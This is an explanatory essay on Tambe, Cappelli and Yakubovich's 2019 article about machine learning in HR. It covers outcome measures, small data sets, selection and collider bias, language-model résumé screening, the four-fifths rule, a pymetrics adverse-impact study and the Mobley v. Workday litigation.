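# Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich on artificial intelligence in human resources management

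## The article and its first problem: defining a good employee

*Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources Management*, a 28-page article by Prasanna Tambe, Peter Cappelli and Valery Yakubovich, was published in the *California Management Review* in August 2019. It is about why employers have struggled to use machine learning to manage staff, and what they might do about it. Human resources, or HR, is the part of an organization that recruits, trains, appraises, pays and dismisses people. Much of the argument applies to hiring algorithms, which are software that scores, ranks or screens job applicants, usually with predictions learned from past data.

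Tambe works on the economics of technology and labour at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and also lists a visiting post on OpenAI's economic research staff since November 2025 (Tambe, 2026). Cappelli directs Wharton's Center for Human Resources and, according to Wharton People Analytics' introduction at a 2024 conference, is a professor of management. Yakubovich, a sociologist with a first degree in mathematics, was at ESSEC Business School in France when the article came out. He has been executive director of Wharton's Mack Institute for Innovation Management since 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Yakubovich, 2024).

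The research drew on talks with practitioners. Fakori's *AI* (2019), a summary for an alliance of business schools, describes a 2018 workshop that brought data science faculty together with the heads of workforce analytics (the statistical study of a company's own staff) at 20 major US corporations. Only 22% of firms said at the time that they had adopted analytics in HR, which Fakori attributes to data scientists not knowing HR and HR staff not knowing analytics. The authors had released a working paper by December 2018, when myHRfuture's *Navigating the hype and impact of AI in HR* (2018) summarized it. The workshop was not a survey, but a company with a head of workforce analytics is probably ahead of most, so the troubles participants reported are unlikely to be smaller elsewhere.

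### How a hiring algorithm learns

Most machine learning in HR is supervised: an analyst fits a model to past cases with a known outcome, so that it predicts the outcome of new cases. Take an imaginary insurer that wants to hire claims handlers and already employs 400 of them. For each it holds some facts from the job application, say years of experience, a test score and the distance from home to office. It also holds one later fact, the appraisal score that a supervisor gave after the first year. That later fact is the outcome measure, the recorded quantity that the model is to predict. A very simple model is a weighted sum:

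predicted appraisal = b₀ + b₁ × experience + b₂ × test score + b₃ × distance

Training means finding the weights b₀ to b₃ that bring the predictions closest to the real appraisals, commonly by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The analyst might fit the weights on 300 handlers and test them on the other 100, because a model can fit the data it was trained on very well and still predict new cases badly. If the model does well on the test, the insurer enters each new applicant's facts and ranks the applicants by predicted appraisal. Commercial systems use far more facts and more flexible formulas, but in all of them the outcome measure is the only definition of a good employee that the computer is given.

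Cappelli compared this with older practice in an August 2019 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. A generation ago, a candidate might have taken an intelligence test, a personality test and a structured interview, and the hiring manager saw a separate score for each and decided how to weigh them. A hiring algorithm combines all of these into one number, along with anything else on the résumé and even commuting distance. Cappelli thinks the single number may well be the better predictor, but it is much harder to say what determines it.

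The working paper treats the modelling as one part of a four-stage AI life cycle, which myHRfuture sets out. The first stage is operations, in which the insurer advertises jobs, interviews and appoints candidates, and appraises employees. (HR attracts data scientists because it performs so many operations and they involve so much money; labour accounts for roughly 60% of US business spending.) The second is data generation, which means extracting the records of these operations from several databases and joining them. In the third, machine learning, the analyst chooses a measure of accuracy and trains the model. In the last, decision-making, a recruiter looks at the scores and chooses whom to interview. The people hired then appear in next year's records, so an early mistake can carry over into the next cycle.

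### Why marketing had it easier

In the abstract, Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich describe a substantial gap between the promise and the reality of AI in HR, and they name four challenges behind it. HR phenomena are complex, which makes good performance hard to define. The data sets are small. Employers must account for their decisions under law and ordinary standards of fairness. Employees may react badly to being managed by an algorithm.

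Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich propose three overlapping principles for addressing these challenges. Causal reasoning means looking for the factors that produce an outcome, not just those that accompany it. Randomization uses chance to assign a treatment in an experiment or to decide between close candidates. Employee contribution gives employees and managers a part in forming and judging the algorithms their employer uses on them.

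HR practitioners had seen their colleagues in marketing and finance succeed with the same tools and wanted to know why they were finding it so hard. Tambe told Knowledge at Wharton that the differences are structural. An advertiser can learn which advertisement works by counting clicks, which are unambiguous, and a busy website quickly yields millions of observations. An employer trying to predict who will leave gets about one data point per employee, and must first decide what a good employee is.

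This comparison makes marketing look a little better than it is, since a company that chases clicks can end up with plenty of visitors and no buyers. But the marketer can compare clicks with sales within days and change course, while the insurer waits a year for its first appraisals and may never find out whether they were right.

Cappelli added two differences. Customers accept that a company with a better machine will use it to make money from them, but there is no such common understanding about how employers may treat staff. People have also studied HR questions for a very long time, so a data scientist is less likely than in marketing to find a pattern nobody had noticed. Still, he called much current HR practice so poor that doing somewhat better might not be hard. Berg and Johnston (2025), in *AI in human resource management: the limits of empiricism*, think even this optimism is misplaced.

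### What the records leave out

The insurer chose appraisal scores as its outcome measure because it already had them. Appraisals are a weak measure of performance because they are unreliable and prone to bias. A strict supervisor and a lenient one can give the same handler different marks, and the same supervisor may mark differently after a bad week. Supervisors may also give lower marks to one group of people whose work is just as good. A model fitted to these scores predicts what supervisors will write. If they mark women down, an accurate model will predict lower scores for women too, and checking it on the 100 handlers kept back will not reveal the bias, since the same supervisors wrote those scores.

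Even a perfectly fair supervisor would have trouble judging employees. Fakori explains that most jobs are fairly complex and depend on other jobs, so one person's performance is difficult to separate from the group's. Suppose the insurer's best handler takes over the claims that no one else could settle. She closes fewer files per week than her colleagues, and their figures look better because of her. If she also spends her afternoons teaching newcomers, quite possibly no database records it.

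One alternative is a more objective measure, such as dismissal for poor performance, which is Fakori's example. This removes some of the subjective judgment that goes into a mark out of five. But supervisors usually influence dismissals too, and a workforce of 400 may have only a handful a year, which is very little data to learn from.

An outcome measure also has to vary among the employees used to train a model. Fakori criticized HireVue, a company that sells video interviews with automated scoring, for training its algorithms on a client's top performers. A model trained only on top performers cannot identify what distinguishes them from other employees. If every top performer at the insurer has a degree, the degree looks essential, even if every weak handler has one too. The criticism is statistically sound but may not apply to HireVue. Cynthia Siemens replied for the company, in a comment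 under the piece, that since 2013 it had trained on current employees at every level of performance. She was told that the original claim was based on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

### Silos, spreadsheets and office politics

All this assumes that the insurer can get the data. Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that the data scientists he and Tambe met in HR departments were struggling just to get the data into one place. Performance scores were in one data set and applicants' attributes in another, and companies tended to throw the applicant data away once they had hired someone. If the insurer had done the same, it would know how well its 400 handlers had performed but not what they had looked like as applicants, so it would have no variables from which to predict performance.

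Some of the obstacles are technical. Tambe mentioned old databases and legacy systems, along with privacy rules such as those in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Companies buy recruitment and pay systems from different vendors, and the systems seldom work together. Fakori reports that most of the practitioners who spoke to the researchers still used Excel to manage data from their various sources. Records also have gaps where somebody skipped a field. Cappelli's colleague Susan Davidson works on methods for handling small data sets with missing entries, but Cappelli said that such methods had not yet reached the people in companies who need them.

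Other obstacles are human. A manager who runs one data set may not want to share it with another group. "It's a data management exercise, but it's also a political exercise internally," Cappelli said. Tambe pointed out that such a manager is hard to overrule because the cost of joining the data is large and certain, while nobody can promise that the analysis will find anything. As a result, companies hired data scientists and then did not know what to do with them.

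Cappelli recommends spending on database management before hiring expensive analysts, and having someone senior decide that the questions are worth the trouble. A couple of companies had gone further and had a kind of joint committee decide on software purchases, so that the performance management team could not buy a system whose data the hiring team couldn't access. That seems the most practical idea in the interview, because it settles the dispute when the software is being bought and is still easy to refuse.

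Buying a finished algorithm from a vendor avoids the work of joining data. But specialized vendors can pool data from hundreds of clients, and it is hard to tell how well a model built from that pool will predict in a particular firm. Cappelli advised employers to test any such product on their own data first. He also said that vendors never build their algorithms on the client's own data, which is too sweeping if Fakori is right that HireVue trained on the client's own employees.

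### Choosing a measure and living with it

According to myHRfuture's account of the working paper, perfect measures of performance do not exist, so employers should choose reasonable ones and stick with them rather than wait for a better definition or keep making changes. If the insurer redesigns its appraisal form every year, a score of four from 2017 means something different from a score of four from 2019, and its 400 cases split into several small groups that it cannot compare.

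The working paper also recommends combining data from several sources and perspectives over time. For appraisals, this could mean using several raters. If each rating is the handler's true performance plus an independent random error with variance σ², the average of k ratings has an error variance of σ²/k, so four raters cut the typical error in half. Averaging reduces the effect of one strict supervisor or one bad week, but not of a prejudice that all four raters share, because a shared error does not cancel out.

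That requires the insurer to find evidence from outside the group of raters, so the advice to link HR data to business data, such as the finance department's, matters more here. If handlers with high appraisals settle claims no better and keep no more customers than the rest, something is wrong with the appraisals. Fakori would keep subjective ratings alongside the objective measures, to capture things like how well someone fits the company's culture. That is reasonable for qualities that business data doesn't record, though a rating of "fit" can easily hide a prejudice the raters share.

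Before any of this, the employer should work out what data its question requires and then audit what it has, because an analyst who starts from the available data will tend to answer whatever question that data suits. A hiring algorithm, for instance, needs records of the candidates the company rejected as well as those it hired. Cappelli would also begin with smaller questions than hiring or promotion. Suggesting a training course based on what similar employees took next is easier to explain and easier for staff to accept.

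The insurer's choice among reasonable measures decides who gets the job. Suppose three people apply: an experienced handler with a long commute, a beginner who lives nearby, and a graduate of the university where the insurer usually recruits. The invented figures below show how people like them fared in the past. The first two percentage columns cover earlier hires, and the last covers earlier applicants.

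| Applicant | Appraisal in the top half | Stayed a year | Got the job on applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, long commute | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| Beginner, lives nearby | 45% | 85% | 10% |
| Graduate of the usual university | 50% | 60% | 40% |

A model that predicts appraisal scores ranks the experienced handler first, one that predicts retention ranks the beginner first, and one that predicts who gets hired ranks the graduate first. The three people are the same in each case, and each model may predict its own outcome accurately. The insurer could blend the measures, but someone would have to decide how many appraisal points a year's stay is worth, which can't be worked out from the data.

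Retention is easy to measure because nobody argues about whether a person is still on the payroll. But it counts a handler who left for a better job as the same kind of failure as one who left in disgrace. Being hired is the riskiest of the three to use, since a model that predicts it reproduces the recruiters' decisions, along with whatever habits shaped them. Amazon's hiring tool, which turned out to be biased against women, is the usual warning about learning from past hiring. Being hired is still a tempting measure because it is the only one of the three that the insurer can observe for every applicant. The insurer never finds out how the people it turned away would have done in the job.

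## Small data sets, causal reasoning and experiments

The second challenge the article identifies is that HR data sets are small, and the outcomes an employer most wants to predict are often the rarest. A hypothetical company with 2,000 employees that dismisses 1% of them a year for poor performance would have only 20 new cases a year from which to learn what a bad hire looks like.

With only 20 dismissals, it is easy to mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose half of all employees have a degree, and degrees have nothing to do with dismissal. The number of graduates among the 20 will usually fall between 6 and 14, so neither 30% nor 70% would suggest a link. If an analyst checks 50 irrelevant traits like this one, about two will fall outside that range by chance and seem related to dismissal. Waiting five years would give the company 100 cases, but by then the jobs, the managers and the appraisal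 form may all have changed.

Large employers have the same problem. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used records from a Fortune 500 company. Their training data covered nearly 49,000 applicants, but only 296 had a job performance rating.

### What a correlation of 0.30 is worth

Psychologists who study hiring measure how well a test works by its validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance. Zero means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in performance that the score explains. Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich point out that with a coefficient of 0.30, the score explains only 9% of the variation. Other factors, such as the quality of the manager and luck, account for the rest.

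That is better than it sounds. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate with an above-average score has about a 60% chance of performing above average, compared with 40% for one with a below-average score. An employer that hires hundreds of people will gain a good deal from those odds, though a rejected applicant has less reason to find them impressive.

In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025) reviewed nearly 20 studies and found that machine learning predicted performance about as well as mental ability tests do, with a correlation of about 0.20 in the raw data and 0.40 after statistical corrections. These correlations explain 4% and 16% of the variation in performance. The 9% in the article falls between them, so it reflects the limits of hiring tests in general more than a failing of algorithms.

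### Borrowing other employers' data

The obvious way to get more cases is to buy a model that a vendor has built from many clients' data. What predicts good work at a bank may not predict it at a warehouse, but some pooled models seem to work at different employers. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff and colleagues (2024) built models to score video interviews across employers, and the scores correlated with performance at 0.24 in five organizations.

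Cappelli's advice to test a vendor's product on your own data is easier to follow than it sounds, because testing a model takes far fewer cases than building one. The test estimates one correlation, whereas a commercial model may have thousands of weights to estimate. The insurer has 400 handlers, and it needs scores and performance records for only about 130 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.24. A company with 30 employees has too few people for this test, because with the same true correlation its result could easily fall anywhere between −0.13 and 0.55. Some vendors have trained models on groups not much larger than 30. Pymetrics, which sells assessment games, used at least 50 of a client's current employees.

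Pooling data from many clients does not correct a badly chosen sample. Data on top performers alone is no more useful from 100 clients than from one. Including all employees is much better, but it still leaves out the applicants the clients rejected.

### The missing applicants

Employers face a selection problem because they see the performance only of people they hired. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on the résumé alone, and 90% of interviews ended without a hire. The company could therefore observe the job performance of only about one applicant in 200.

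A vendor can give every applicant an outcome by training its model to predict the recruiter's decision, or by counting everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues explain that both methods confuse the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

Selection also makes useful tests look useless. Suppose the insurer takes only applicants who score above 80 on its entry test. Its handlers' scores then vary so little that they can't account for much of the difference in performance, even if the test did an excellent job of keeping out weak applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the usual correction is:

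corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among hires. If r is 0.20 and u is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.29. The formula assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds for the people the insurer rejected, but the insurer has no data to check this.

Researchers at Amazon recommend a more general correction in *Inverse Propensity Weighting for Evaluating Employee Assessments*. The method gives more weight to hires who were unlikely to get the job, so that someone with a 10% chance of being hired counts as ten people. In simulations, it worked in more situations than the traditional corrections. But they recommend it to researchers with large data sets, which most HR departments lack.

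Selection can even create relationships that don't exist among applicants. Imagine 400 applicants, of whom the firm hires everyone with at least one strength:

| Grades | Conscientiousness | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 100 |
| High | Low | 100 | 100 |
| Low | High | 100 | 100 |
| Low | Low | 100 | 0 |

Among the applicants, grades and conscientiousness are unrelated, since half of each grade group is conscientious. Among the 300 hires, 50% of those with high grades are conscientious, compared with 100% of those with low grades, because applicants with low grades were hired only if they were conscientious. This is collider bias, a false relationship between two traits that appears because both affected who was selected into the data.

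Now suppose that conscientious people do better work, that grades make no difference, and that the firm's records contain only the grades. A model trained on the hires will learn that low grades predict good work. If the firm then uses the model on all new applicants, it will favour people with low grades, half of whom aren't conscientious. More data of the same kind won't help, since 300,000 hires chosen in this way would show the same 50% and 100%. Knowing how the firm chose does help, because adding conscientiousness to the model removes the false effect of grades.

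The same caution applies to real findings. *Decision Traces* (2026) linked screening signals to later outcomes for insurance agents, and questioned whether keywords for experience on a résumé predict success. They may well not, but if recruiters had been screening on experience, the novices they let through probably had something else in their favour. Experience would then look less useful among the hires than it was among the applicants.

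### A few causes instead of many correlations

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich propose causal reasoning as a way to work with small data sets. An employer uses theory to pick a few factors that probably cause the outcome, then tests them on the data it has or in a randomized trial. This needs fewer cases, partly because testing fewer factors produces fewer false patterns. For example, an analyst who tests three factors instead of 50 will seldom find even one false pattern in data on 20 dismissals.

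Say the insurer notices that handlers with long commutes leave sooner. A conventional hiring algorithm would mark distant applicants down. An analyst who asks why might suspect that the commute wears people out, or that people who live far away took the job as a stopgap. The insurer could find out by letting a randomly chosen half of its distant handlers work from home two days a week. If more of them stay than in the other half, the commute was at least part of the reason handlers left, and the insurer has a way to keep good people whom the algorithm would have turned away.

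Because the insurer assigns the benefit at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else on average, including things nobody recorded. But an experiment also needs enough people. With 100 handlers in each group and 60% normally staying, the insurer could reliably detect an increase to about 78%. It would often miss an increase to 65%, which would still be well worth having.

Experiments are harder to apply to hiring itself, because an employer can't randomly assign conscientiousness to people. It can, however, vary how it chooses them. Once an algorithm decides whom to hire, all future data will come from people it approved, so the authors suggest switching it off from time to time. An insurer that hires 100 handlers a year and fills a tenth of the jobs without the algorithm will learn from ten people a year. That's slow, but the insurer would otherwise learn even less about the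 people its algorithm rejects.

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich concede that their approach has drawbacks. A model limited to a few causes will usually predict less well than one that uses every correlation it can find, and an employer that switches off a good algorithm will make some worse hires. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites research by Hoffman and colleagues in which managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations were associated with shorter employee tenure. Managers didn't make those exceptions at random, so this is only a rough guide to how much worse hiring would be without the algorithm.

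### An algorithm that explores

Li and colleagues tried a more targeted way of learning about unfamiliar applicants. They had 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The outcome was whether an interviewed applicant was hired. They trained two models on the applicants from before 2018, then used each to select interviewees from the 39,947 who applied later. Each model selected as many people as the recruiters had, and the researchers retrained it after every 100 applicants.

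One model used ordinary supervised machine learning and ranked people by their predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for exploration:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greater for applicants whose education, work history and demographics are unusual in the training data. In an invented example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 12% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 16, while one with 10% and 6 points scores about 22. The exploring model ranks the second applicant first for interview. The bonus for uncertainty shrinks as results for similar applicants come in. Unlike a lottery between close candidates, this method always produces the same ranking from the same data.

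| Who chose the interviewees | Hired after interview | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models roughly tripled the hiring yield, but the supervised model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, the share was 14%, still higher than among the interviewees the recruiters chose.

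The two models' yields are estimates, because the test ran on past data. If a model picked someone the recruiters had rejected, there was no interview result, so Li and colleagues inferred one from similar applicants who were interviewed. That would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't capture. But the company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If screeners could spot such weaknesses, the few people chosen by the strict ones should have done better in interviews. They didn't, so the estimates are probably not far off.

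It's less clear that exploration led to useful learning. The exploring model's estimated yield was slightly lower overall, though the two models' yields were essentially identical by the end of the period. Neither model visibly learned anything over the 16 months. The exploring model did learn faster in a simulation, but the researchers had designed it so that one group of applicants steadily improved.

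Being hired is also different from doing the job well. Among the few employees with performance ratings, the people whom recruiters would have favoured did slightly worse, if anything, and the models' scores had little or no relation to the ratings. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* has better evidence. Candidates picked by a machine but not by human screeners were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and get an offer than candidates picked by both. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many of the gains came from candidates with unconventional backgrounds, so an algorithm trained on past data can do more than repeat the recruiters' habits.

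### Language models and the small-data problem

The article predates the language models that employers now use to read résumés and interview answers. Developers have already trained these models on an enormous amount of text, so an employer only has to write down what it is looking for. The insurer could score applicants this way even if it had never dismissed anyone. An employer with little data can therefore get scores, but it will find it hard to check whether they predict anything.

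Recent comparisons of language models with purpose-built models are encouraging. In *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, Couvillion (2025) trained conventional models to rate workplace competencies using 636 employees from an online panel, then tested them and a language model on 103 part-time MBA students in China. The language model's scores added more to the prediction of work outcomes, though the change of population may have put the conventional models at a disadvantage. Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer, in *Taking it easy*, found that off-the-shelf language models scored the text of performance appraisals nearly as well as models trained for the purpose. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the vendor Eightfold found its own specialized model more accurate than every general one it tested, but it has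 a commercial interest in that result.

Evidence that the scores predict how people later perform is still limited. In the working paper *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults. Adding scores from an untrained language model to participants' own personality questionnaires somewhat improved predictions of helpful behaviour at work. None of the participants was applying for a real job, and they reported on their own behaviour. The experiment with 70,000 applicants tested AI as an interviewer and left the hiring decisions to people.

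Most other studies check whether a model reads applications sensibly. Employers can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so Castleman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made up pairs of résumés in which one candidate had more of the relevant qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, but models did worse when the candidates were more alike, as serious contenders for a job often are. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that scores changed when a résumé presented the same competence differently. The models tested included small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, so the result may not hold for the best current models.

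Stronger models have also been inconsistent. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings of interview answers from nine frontier models. The models used a five-point scale almost as if it had two points, and repeat ratings of the same answer were unreliable. An employer can average 20 runs of a model far more cheaply than 20 supervisors' ratings, but averaging won't remove an error that all the runs share.

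So the insurer still needs to compare the scores with its own outcomes, and language models make that easier. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes setting aside some interviews with employees whose performance is known, having the model score them, and checking whether the high scorers are the better performers. The insurer could do the same with its handlers' old applications, if it kept them, and 130 would be enough for a useful first answer. But those handlers all got through the old hiring process, so the insurer will have to hire some people the model would reject to find out whether it is wrong about them.

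## Fairness and employment law

The third challenge in the article is that employers have to justify their decisions to courts and to the people affected. Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that data scientists talk about optimization while HR, partly because of the law, talks about fairness, and that the two don't often go together. An algorithm may recommend people who resemble those who did well in the past, who in his account were white men.

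### How models pick up discrimination

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich argue that a model trained on past decisions will repeat the discrimination in them, and they give Amazon's hiring tool as their example. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected this but couldn't rule out that something else on a résumé was having the same effect, and Amazon abandoned the project.

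Deleting sex or race from the data isn't enough, because other facts correlate with them. Cappelli mentions the courses people took in college. Suppose the insurer had 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and its recruiters hired 30% of the men and 15% of the women without caring what anyone had studied. If 500 of the men and 100 of the women had engineering degrees, the recruiters hired 27.5% of the engineers but about 20% of everyone else, because most of the engineers were men.

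A model trained to predict hiring from degree subject will rank engineers first. If the insurer fills the same 450 jobs by picking engineers at random, it will hire about 37.5% of the men and 7.5% of the women. Although the model has no information about sex, the insurer will then hire women at a fifth of the rate of men, down from half when the recruiters chose.

In the theory behind *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, an algorithm trained on biased human decisions can remove the bias if those decisions were noisy enough. If recruiters who undervalue women still hire some of them more or less by chance, the records will show how well those women worked, and a model trained on performance can learn that the recruiters undervalued them. If the recruiters never hire women, the model has no such records to learn from. Noise also doesn't help if the model is trained to predict who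 was hired, because it then averages out the recruiters' inconsistency and reproduces their bias.

### The legal paradox

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich find it paradoxical that an algorithm's bias is easier to prove than that of the many supervisors whose judgment it replaces, even though the algorithm may be less biased. If 200 supervisors each hire in their own way, a rejected applicant will struggle to show a pattern, but if they all use one algorithm, a court can look at its scores for every applicant.

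Cappelli (2018), in *Harnessing the Transparency of Hiring Algorithms*, wrote that AT&T probably had some of the most sophisticated hiring practices of the 1970s, but courts held that they discriminated against protected groups. He suspects that other companies concluded that systematic testing invited investigation, and that this is partly why so many gave it up. He wrongly guessed that many employers would refuse to use hiring algorithms for the same reason. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

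Easier proof of discrimination is a problem only from the employer's point of view. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) agree that the ambiguity of human decisions makes discrimination very hard to prove. They see algorithms as an opportunity to detect it, if the law imposes suitable requirements. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns employers that a single biased algorithm can affect thousands of people, which multiplies the liability.

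An employer also cannot assume that its algorithm is less biased than its recruiters. In the test by Li and colleagues, ordinary supervised learning chose a much smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

### What counts as adverse impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral procedure that disadvantages a protected group. Brookings reports that vendors usually avoid disparate treatment by leaving traits such as race and sex out of their models. Disparate impact is harder to avoid because of the correlations described above.

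The usual evidence for disparate impact is adverse impact, a selection rate for a protected group substantially below that of the most selected group. Investigators measure it with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, a hiring rate for one group that is less than 80% of another group's is a warning sign of discrimination. In an example from Fortune (2019), an employer that hires 10% of its male candidates may have to justify its hiring if it hires less than 8% of its female candidates.

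The difference should also be larger than chance would readily produce. A common test divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. If the insurer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.7 but z is only about 1. With ten times as many people and the same rates, z is about 3. A small employer can therefore have a low ratio that isn't statistically significant.

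Adverse impact doesn't by itself make a procedure illegal. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it serves a business need, which for a hiring algorithm usually means showing that the scores predict performance. Even then, as Brookings explains, the employer loses if the plaintiff can identify another procedure that would serve the same purpose with less adverse impact.

Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that employers have no protection unless they can show that the algorithm predicts performance in their own workplace. This is slightly too strong, because the 1978 guidelines sometimes let an employer rely on a study from elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough. It is still good advice, because the insurer can test the algorithm on about 130 handlers, and a plaintiff's lawyer could challenge a vendor's study of bank clerks on many points.

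### Four million applications

An employer or vendor can also miss adverse impact by adding up the wrong numbers. Suppose the insurer uses one vendor's algorithms for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Sales agent | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for White applicants |
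| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each gap is statistically significant. When the insurer pools the two jobs, the disparities cancel out completely, but Black applicants for the claims job are still selected at a lower rate.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in data from pymetrics, a vendor of assessment games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend", and employers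 typically rejected the 42% of applications that fell below it.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, and the company's researchers had earlier reached a similar result. But Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of tests. Black applicants submitted 25.87% of their applications to the positions with adverse impact. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected racial group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

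The gaps canceled out less neatly than in the insurer's two jobs. Only about 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so pooling mostly diluted large gaps with small ones. The result is still awkward for pymetrics, because it tries to remove bias from each model it builds and its games contain none of the names or hobbies that can reveal someone's race on a résumé.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the same people were rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. If the ten decisions were independent and each had the average 42% chance of rejection, the figure would be about one person in 6,000. Some positions rejected a much larger share of applicants, but the observed rate was still above chance after the researchers accounted for this. One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for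 any application in the next 330 days, so one poor result could hurt several applications.

Applying more widely would help applicants. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When they simulated a more realistic search, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

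It is harder to say whether these repeated rejections were unfair, because the data include no independent measure of applicants' ability, and someone who would do all ten jobs badly should be rejected ten times. Bommasani and colleagues point out that chance explains repeated rejections well in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. That comparison is weaker evidence against pymetrics than it looks, because the experimenters designed the applications to be about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject.

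More importantly for the law, the study doesn't measure whether the scores predict performance. If they do, the employers may have a defence, but if they don't, thousands of people lost their chance at a job for no good reason. A model trained to recognize current employees could easily fail to predict performance, because holding a job doesn't mean doing it well. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model was available or whom the employers hired. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and many lived outside the US, where the four-fifths rule doesn't apply.

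### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case on hiring algorithms is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated against him and others because of race, age and disability. Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether they could sue it.

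On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the plaintiffs argue that it was the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). She reasoned, according to the National Law Review, that employers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them on to interview. A vendor may therefore be liable along with its clients.

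In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to bring their age claims together. Four other plaintiffs had joined Mobley. They alleged that they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Lin wrote that the question of disparate impact was "susceptible to common proof", as quoted in MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025). This supports the article's paradox, since common proof would be hard to find for the decisions of thousands of separate hiring managers.

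Lin ruled again on June 22, 2026. Claims Journal reports that she allowed claims under California law, even from people outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday denies discriminating and says that its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits, but that defence would be weak if the plaintiffs are right about proxies.

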